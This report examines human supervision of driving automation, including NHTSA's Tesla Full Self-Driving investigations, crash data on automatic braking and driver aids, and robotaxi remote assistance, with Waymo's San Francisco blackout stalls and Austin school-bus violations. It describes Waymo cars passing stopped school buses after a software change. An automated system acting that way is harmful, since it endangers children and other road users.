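The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the false alarms. The team had 6,500 disengagements in its data and counted about six seconds around each. If those came from the same 420 hours, these moments made up about 2.6 per cent of the driving. If the flag is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time, both in these moments and in the rest of the driving, an hour would contain about 84 correctly flagged seconds and 337 wrongly flagged ones, so about four out of five flagged seconds would be false alarms. Many would come in clusters, and some would mark difficult moments that Autopilot happened to get through. Still, a driver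 who heard that many warnings would probably start to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real trouble.

The team also tried the idea on image recognition. Whenever two networks disagreed about an image, it went to a simulated person who was assumed to be always right. The share of images whose correct label was not among the system's five best guesses fell from 8.0 to 2.8 per cent. A real driver, however, has to look up, understand the warning and act within seconds. The researchers installed the system in a Tesla Model S and reported that it gave useful warnings in rush-hour traffic, but one demonstration can't show whether it makes drivers safer.

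### The Full Self-Driving investigations

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's newer software warns drivers when its cameras are impaired. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, and Tesla added a feature, which NHTSA calls degradation detection, that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them. If the feature fails, the driver gets no warning that the software is working with poor camera images.

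The investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes and covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this stage typically precedes a recall and that the investigation now covers 3,203,754 cars. The upgrade was based on nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla has since updated the feature, but Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

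Nine crashes among millions of cars are too few to show that the software is unusually dangerous, and Electrek reports that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes. But the crash reports do suggest how supervision breaks down. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Stricter eye monitoring would not have told them that the software was impaired.

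In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving after reports that they had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency article, cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver can see a red light as well as the software can, so an attentive driver has a better chance of correcting these errors than errors caused by fog.

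NHTSA also sends teams to individual crashes. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that the agency has opened nearly 50 such investigations since 2016 into Teslas that may have been using driver assistance. One of the most recent involves a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that outside researchers have lacked. The agency wants to know how long the software takes to detect poor visibility, how soon it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the software giving up control. It also asked for the miles driven each month since July 2024 in every mode, from manual driving to Full Self-Driving. With those mileages and complete crash reports, NHTSA could calculate the crash rate in each mode.

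## When the software corrects the driver, and what crash records show

With crash-avoidance systems, the person drives and the software monitors, which reverses the roles in supervised driving. The best-studied example is automatic emergency braking, which has been on ordinary cars long enough for researchers to estimate how many crashes it prevents.

### How a car decides to brake

The car detects an object ahead using radar, a camera or both. It estimates the time to collision from the gap and the closing speed. When that time gets short, the car warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond and the time gets shorter still, the car brakes.

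Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, and a stationary car is 50 metres ahead. The time to collision is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5 seconds. With hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. If the warning sounds at 50 metres, the driver has 1.25 seconds to start braking hard. If the driver does nothing, the software must start braking by 25 metres to prevent the crash. If it waits until 20 metres, the car still hits the stationary one, but at about 20 mph and with a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

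The last safe moment to brake comes earlier at higher speeds. At 67 mph the same car needs 56 metres to stop, so it has to brake almost 1.9 seconds before it would otherwise hit the stationary car. A system that always waited until 1.25 seconds would hit the stationary car at 39 mph.

Braking earlier would prevent more crashes but also cause more false braking, because drivers often get close to something and then slow down or steer away in time. Suppose that over a million miles, drivers come within 2.5 seconds of an obstacle 1,000 times and within 1.25 seconds 20 times, and that five of those 20 approaches would end in a crash. A system that braked at 2.5 seconds might prevent all five crashes, but it would brake needlessly 995 times. One that braked at 1.25 seconds would brake needlessly only 15 times, but it would brake too late at motorway speeds or on a wet road.

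Needless braking can cause a crash if the car behind is too close, and it gives drivers a reason to switch the system off. Uber's engineers had a similar worry when they programmed their Tempe test car to delay hard braking for one second. A false warning does much less harm, so a car can warn the driver early and wait longer before braking.

### Why this is easier for people

The formula for failures, r = e × m + c, also applies when the software corrects the driver. Here e is the rate of the driver's dangerous errors, m is the share of them that the software fails to correct, and c is the rate at which the software causes failures by braking when it shouldn't. Better software lowers m directly, and the driver still has plenty to do. In supervised driving, better software can raise m by making the human monitor less alert.

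The driver steers and brakes throughout, so the skills stay in use. The person is driving both when an emergency begins and when it ends, so there is no takeover. The software checks the road as often in the second hour as in the first. It has blind spots, but a radar doesn't fail because the driver is reading a text message. When a person supervises a camera, by contrast, fog can keep both from seeing the road.

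IIHS (2024) notes that most people leave crash-avoidance features on all the time because they rarely notice them, but switch on supervised driving only occasionally.

If the braking system misses a hazard, the driver should be no worse off than in a car without the system, but only if having it doesn't make people drive less carefully.

### What automatic braking prevents

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers and NHTSA share data that MITRE analyzes. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine car makers with police crash reports from 16 states. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) then used the same data to study injuries.

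Police reports don't include mileage, so PARTS accounted for how much each group of cars was driven by counting the crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. The car's own braking system should hardly affect those. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. If cars with the system did so 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be 49 per cent.

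The table gives PARTS's estimates of how much each system reduces the relevant crashes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2)* | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
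| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |

*Crashes with a reported injury only.

Halving a common type of crash is a large effect. The benefit is smaller for the worst injuries, perhaps because the crashes that cause them often involve high speeds or drunk drivers. The systems have also improved. They reduced all crashes with the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those of 2021 to 2023.

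The narrow intervals reflect the huge sample and don't protect against bias. For example, cars that brake suddenly may get hit from behind more often, which would make the system look better than it is. If those crashes rose by 10 per cent, a true reduction of 44 per cent would appear as 49 per cent. But *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), which used odometer readings instead, found much the same effect. It compared Nissan Rogues with and without automatic braking on motorways and similar roads, and estimated a 49 per cent reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead, with a much wider interval of 29 to 64 per cent.

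Neither study's data showed whether the driver had left the system on, so both measure the effect of having it in the car. The effect when it is on could be larger.

The evidence on pedestrian crashes is less settled. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* cites a 27 per cent reduction, three times PARTS's estimate. The same page reports that warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 27 per cent, while warnings with automatic braking cut them by half. Warnings alone therefore prevent roughly half as many rear-end crashes, because the driver still has to hear the warning and react.

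Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, compared bundles of features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), claims for damage to other people's property were 13 per cent lower with basic automatic braking and 39 per cent lower with the fullest bundle. Automatic braking in reverse added a large reduction, because many claims come from car parks. An alert for tired or distracted drivers added no measurable reduction, though it may have activated too rarely to make a difference. The larger bundles were also fitted to newer cars with better versions of the older features, so the gain from any one addition is uncertain.

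### Whether drivers take more risks

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when a safety measure makes an activity feel safer. In the strongest version of the idea, risk homeostasis theory, people aim for a level of risk they find acceptable. Better brakes would then have no lasting effect on crashes, because drivers would respond by driving faster or paying less attention.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested this with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment prevented cautious drivers from choosing the safer cars, which can distort comparisons between ordinary owners. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in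 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

Writers on risk usually cite the study as evidence that the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others. It is good evidence that drivers can compensate for better brakes. But the researchers studied behaviour years after the accidents they counted, so they couldn't directly link the behaviour to the accidents. Taxi drivers also spend all day learning what their brakes can do, and they have a financial reason to hurry.

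American crash data at first seemed to show the same pattern. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes an early analysis in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 24 per cent fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. In one closed-course experiment, people who had practised with anti-lock brakes and heard about their benefits drove faster and braked later than people with ordinary brakes.

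To see whether this happened in normal traffic, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio and used their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. The brakes made no significant difference to speed on wet or dry roads. The team concluded that drivers were not adapting to the brakes in real traffic, but the evidence doesn't fully support that. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly, though not significantly, faster on average at every site, and a speed gun can't measure attention or how late drivers brake.

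The extra crashes may have other explanations. A NHTSA survey found that many drivers misunderstood anti-lock brakes and how the pedal feels when the brakes activate. On loose gravel, anti-lock brakes lengthened stopping distances by 27.2 per cent on average. NHTSA's 2000 analysis, which included newer cars, no longer found an increase in run-off-road crashes. If drivers always offset the benefit of better brakes by taking more risks, that increase should have persisted.

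Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, also seems to help. Using German accident data, Matthes (2013) found that stability control and anti-lock brakes reduce the damage in crashes that other drivers cause. This would be hard to explain if drivers cancelled out the whole benefit by driving less carefully, but it doesn't show whether drivers with these systems cause more crashes themselves.

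Crash records for automatic emergency braking already include the effects of any extra risk-taking, so a reduction of about half is what remains after drivers have adapted. The oldest cars in PARTS's data had been on the road for up to eight years, and cars of model years 2015 to 2017 still showed a 46 per cent reduction, so extra risk-taking clearly hasn't cancelled all of the benefit. PARTS compared model years, not early and later years of ownership, so it can't rule out that some of the benefit fades as owners get used to the system.

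One reason may be that drivers rarely experience emergency braking, so they have few chances to learn to rely on it. Adaptive cruise control, which works constantly, has mixed effects. The research Cicchino reviews links it with longer gaps to the car ahead, but drivers look away from the road more when the car also steers. With these features, people may compensate by paying less attention instead of driving faster.

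### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota Research Institute wants to extend this arrangement beyond emergency braking. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes the institute's Guardian concept. Avinash Balachandran, who heads the institute, presented it with John Leonard, an MIT professor who works with the institute. In one scenario, a camera detects that the driver has fallen asleep, and the car guides itself to a safe stop. In Leonard's demonstration, the system detected that the driver wasn't aware of the road, took control, and offered it back once the driver was alert.

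A second demonstration dealt with cars sliding out of control. In a video, a car drove round a winding test track with obstacles, and the system took over when the car was about to leave the road. Balachandran said the system could handle the car in ways a regular driver could not. These demonstrations show that the manoeuvres are possible on a track, but not how often the system would intervene wrongly in traffic or how many crashes it would prevent.

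Guardian could be useful well before it is good enough to replace a driver. Balachandran remarked that engineers can reach 90 per cent of a capability fairly easily but find the last 10 per cent very hard. Handling only 90 per cent of dangerous situations would be unacceptable in a driverless car, but a guardian that corrected 90 per cent of a driver's dangerous errors would prevent most crashes, provided it rarely intervened when the driver was right.

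That condition is harder to meet for Guardian than for emergency braking, because Guardian has to judge the driver as well as the road. *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Fridman, 2019) argues that shared driving needs only good perception of the road but exceptional sensing of the driver. Fridman's prototype combined the two to estimate risk, which rose when a driver repeatedly looked at a phone. Guardian also brings back the takeover problem, since it eventually has to return control to someone who was recently asleep.

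### Whether supervised driving reduces crashes

There is much less evidence that supervised driving prevents crashes. HLDI's study of 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues linked automatic braking with 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's supervised driving feature, brought no further reduction. But insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that such a feature could not prevent, so a benefit on motorways might not show up in them.

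Cicchino therefore looked only at the relevant kinds of crash, using police reports from 17 states. She compared cars that had both supervised driving and crash-avoidance features with otherwise similar cars that had only the crash-avoidance features. She also checked slow roads, where drivers would seldom use supervised driving.

| Crashes | On motorways and similar roads | On other roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
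|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer (0 to 45) | 43% fewer (20 to 59) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% fewer (0 to 44) | 31% fewer (7 to 49) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% fewer (32 fewer to 17 more) | No significant difference |

The Nissans showed a large reduction in crashes even on slow roads, where people hardly use supervised driving, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. This makes the motorway figures less encouraging than they look on their own. Headlights are one possible explanation. The difference in motorway lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark, and IIHS reports that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights.

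The slow-road check is imperfect because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads without being any safer there. Their motorway figures would also understate the system's benefit.

The BMW result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or some harm. A real benefit could be hard to find because people use these features so little. If owners used one for 20 per cent of their motorway miles and it halved their crashes while it was on, their motorway crashes would fall by only 10 per cent, too little for the BMW study to detect. In one study of cars with Super Cruise, General Motors' version, drivers had never used it in 28 per cent of the vehicles.

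PARTS also found that cars with lane centring, the steering half of supervised driving, had 4.4 per cent fewer road-departure crashes than cars with no lane features. Cars with only lane warnings and lane keeping had 5.3 per cent fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the figures were 10.6 and 9.2 per cent. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so there is no clear sign that continuous steering prevents more of these crashes than a brief correction when the car starts to drift.

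Even a very good supervised driving feature could prevent only a small share of crashes if people used it only on motorways. Cicchino calculates that 6 per cent of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstate highways. Crash-avoidance systems already prevent some crashes of these kinds. But the cars in her study had early systems, and newer ones might do better or worse.

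IIHS's leaders describe the evidence differently. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says partial automation can have "a positive safety benefit" but worries that it will encourage distraction. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, his colleague Jessica Jermakian says the institute's data show no benefit. Her account fits the published crash studies better.

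### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's own figures look far more favourable. The company publishes how many miles its cars travel between crashes with its driving features on, and compares this with the figure for Teslas driven without them and with the US average. These comparisons have several problems.

Differences in road type can distort comparisons of crash rates. In 2021, interstates carried 26 per cent of US traffic by distance but had only 10 per cent of the crashes, according to Cicchino. If drivers used a feature only on interstates and it had no effect on safety, they would still travel 2.6 times as far between crashes as the average US driver. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for freeway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. The adjustment should matter less for Full Self-Driving,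 which people also use on city streets, but drivers still choose when to turn it on and may avoid using it in the hardest conditions.

Vehicle age also favours Tesla when it compares its cars with the US average. The average car on American roads is nearly 13 years old, as Motor1 notes, and most cars of that age lack automatic emergency braking. Teslas are newer and have it, so they should crash less than average even when people drive them by hand. Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes much of this problem, but it doesn't account for differences in roads or drivers.

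Tesla's definition of a crash may matter even more. Tesla has counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint activates, whereas national figures include many milder crashes that people report to the police. Suppose only one police-reported crash in three sets off an airbag. Counting only those crashes would make any car look three times as safe. Together with the interstate effect, this could make a feature that did nothing appear almost eight times as safe as the average driver.

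Definitions can also make automated cars look worse than they are, if a comparison counts every crash that companies report but only the human crashes reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, IIHS reviewed 736 crash reports involving automated vehicles before comparing robotaxis with people. It judged that only 22 per cent were crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Until the rules changed in 2025, a company might have had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. IIHS also estimates that people never report about half of their crashes.

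A fair test of Tesla's features would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, in similar conditions, with one definition of a crash. It would also have to account for differences between people who use the features and people who don't. The Munich researchers did this by assigning drivers at random. Tesla isn't one of the 11 car makers in PARTS, so the largest independent crash studies don't include its cars.

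## Remote helpers for cars without drivers

A robotaxi has no driver to correct it, so its software has to handle emergencies alone. Robotaxi companies still employ people to help with situations the software can't resolve, but they work in offices, sometimes thousands of miles away. The car contacts them when it needs help, so they don't have to watch a road for hours in case something goes wrong. This avoids much of the vigilance problem of supervised driving, but the car has to detect when it needs help, and someone has to give the right answer before the delay causes further problems.

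Much of the public information about this work comes from Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. He published their replies and a critical report by his office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders can check few of the claims in the companies' replies.

### One request from start to finish

Aurora's driverless trucks can request advice from a remote specialist when they meet an unusual road closure. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the specialist to a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. If nobody responds to the request, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

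Motional, a robotaxi company, gives a more detailed example in its reply to Markey. A car arrives at a pick-up area with unfamiliar traffic controls. It stops and sends the remote centre a picture of the situation and a plan for getting through. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. The software checks the surroundings again before the car moves, and keeps it stopped if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

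Waymo's cars often keep driving while they wait for an answer. According to Waymo's reply, a car may request more context even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. Some requests are trivial, such as to check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, and others are for a path around an obstacle. Waymo's system sends each request to an agent trained for that type, who usually replies within seconds and then returns to a common pool.

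The car can reject a remote agent's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross the path. This check lets the companies use advice from someone who sees the street only through cameras, with a slight delay.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes, is a different job from giving a car advice. Delays matter much more because the driver has to react to moving traffic. Research that Markey's office cites suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph travels almost nine metres in that time. Advice to a stationary car can arrive a second late without causing harm, provided the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

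Six of the seven companies say their helpers never drive the cars. The seventh, Tesla, replied that its operators can take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla says direct control lets it move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Its operators can also change the car's path or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards.

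Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stopped in a fast lane next to the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep off the road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

The difference between advising a car and driving it is clear for steering but less clear for decisions. A helper who tells a car that the road is open has not touched the controls, but may have decided where the car goes.

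### What the companies disclosed

Markey asked each company how long messages take to travel between its cars and its helpers. His office's report gives these figures:

| Company | Typical delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US centres, 250 to centres abroad | No figure |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No figure |
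| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to the car | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure | No figure |

These are only transmission times. They exclude the wait for a free agent and the time the agent takes to understand the scene, either of which can be far longer.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that messages take longer to reach them and that they hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. The extra delay is a tenth of a second, which should make little difference to an answer that takes several seconds. The objection about licences is stronger, since an agent may have to interpret American signs and road rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local American rules and leaves the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and police, to staff in the United States.

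All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that they could be misleading because companies don't count requests in a standard way. May Mobility has a point, since a question about a dirty seat shouldn't count the same as one about a blocked road, but that is a reason to publish the figures by type of request.

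Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drives more than four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, but the fleet includes cars parked in depots, so each agent serves fewer active cars.

Mileage provides a better comparison. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, with 70 agents on duty at a time. Waymo therefore pays for about 11 seconds of agent time per mile. The cars must use less than that, because agents spend some of their time waiting for requests or doing tasks unrelated to driving.

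### How many helpers a fleet needs

A company can estimate its staffing needs by adding up the time its agents will spend on requests:

agents busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

The request rates below are invented, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cars, each asking once an hour | 3,000 | 25 |
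| 2,000 cars asking once an hour, 1,000 asking every five minutes | 14,000 | About 117 |

On the ordinary day, 25 agents would be busy on average, but a company with only 25 would often keep cars waiting because requests don't arrive evenly. If the requests are independent, the number of agents needed at any moment typically varies by about five either way. Forty agents would almost always be enough, and 70 would be more than enough.

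On the bad day, cars send 14,000 requests an hour, but 70 agents can answer only 8,400. The queue would eventually stop growing because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. If agents answered in order, waits would settle at around four minutes. A car stopped for that long can block a junction, and the cars behind it may then need help too.

The ordinary calculation works only while cars need help for separate reasons. A roadworks crew might leave a few cars needing help, but a power cut can affect hundreds at once. The agents would then be short of time even if all their answers were perfect.

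### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car might first ask a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

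The cars handled the outage for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level and answers began to take longer. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or returning them to depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also that a backlog of requests delayed responses. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

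According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met California's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams and erratic human drivers.

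*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which reached its destination 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars stopped in the road still needed someone to move them.

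SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its records can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout itself.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations before Waymo had published its account. He suggested that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents would by itself. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, an agent who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still can't move because the one in front is waiting for help. The system would need to find the car at the front and free it first.

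Smith also questions whether such a car belongs at SAE Level 4, where the software must bring the car to a safe state without human help. He argues that Level 3 may be a better classification if the car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. The remote agent would then resemble an on-call driver responsible for many cars at once. Waymo says its cars can find somewhere to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. In the blackout, at least some cars apparently still had a connection but got no timely answer, and they waited where they were.

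Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would cause problems that nobody has programmed an alert for. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the outage shows that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

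### The school bus in Austin

Cars waited too long for answers in San Francisco. In Austin, Texas, a car got its answer, but the answer was wrong.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an encounter between an empty Waymo and a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction, and state law required traffic in both directions to stop.

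The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody crashed.

The NTSB calls this account preliminary and has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delayed the image. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the car had already stopped for the bus when it contacted the agent. The agent might have misread the image or pressed the wrong key.

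In the formula for failures, this was a harmful correction, because the car had made the right decision and a person reversed it. All seven companies say their software would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office takes the incident as a reason to doubt them. The claim can be true of some advice, since software that detects a cyclist can refuse a route that would hit the cyclist. But this car's software sent a question about the bus because it couldn't interpret the scene with enough confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. Human help is most useful on questions the software can't answer, which are also the questions where the software is least able to catch a human mistake.

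A second agent could check answers that would let a car pass a possible school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. But they would look at the same image, so an unclear one could mislead both. The check would also double the staff time for those requests and make the cars wait longer.

### What went wrong with the other buses

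The Austin school district had been reporting Waymos that passed its buses since the start of the school year. At first the main cause seems to have been the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, some cars stopped for a school bus, but the software treated them as blocking the bus, and they drove on while children might still be crossing.

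Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The update programmed the cars to stay stopped for a bus with its signals on, even if they seemed to be blocking it.

But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin by late January, some of them after the recall, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. A software fix could not have prevented the incident on 12 January. Outside Waymo and the investigations, no one knows how many of the others involved a wrong answer from an agent.

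Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, as five vehicles did alongside the Waymo. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. He is confident that Waymo's cars do better than people around school buses. He may be right, but the totals don't show it, because people drive far more of the cars in Austin. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

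The investigations are still open. CBS News reported in January 2026 that the NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so a result could come in early 2027. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

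### Robotaxi crash records

The blocked ambulance and the passed school bus don't count as crashes, so a company could have an excellent crash record despite a serious problem with remote assistance.

Waymo's safety record looks excellent. In its reply to Markey, the company claims that over 127 million miles with no driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives similar company figures, including 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR also reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

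A difference that large is unlikely to come from definitions alone, especially as serious injuries are harder to overlook than dented bumpers. But Waymo chooses where its cars drive and when to suspend service, so it has to compare them with human drivers on the same streets and in the same conditions. The mileage is also too low to conclude much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only one or two deaths over the same distance.

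Other measures are harder to interpret. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a summary of company filings in California, lists 7.1 Waymo collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, up by 0.9 from the quarter before. It gives no comparable figure for human drivers and doesn't show which collisions the Waymo caused. Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, though that count depends on who assigns fault. By the usual rule of thumb, that record is compatible with a true rate as high as one at-fault incident in about 570,000 miles.

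Tesla is even harder to compare. It began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to monitor the cars, so its crash rate, as with supervised driving, reflects the software and the person together. Comparing that rate with Waymo's record with nobody on board would make Tesla's software look safer than it is. Motional's figures would need the same caution, because its cars typically run with a supervisor on board.

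Remote helpers can assist after a crash but can't always react in time to prevent one. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into a street near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's own model. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a remote agent then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had no part in the braking, which was over long before anyone in Michigan could have reacted. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

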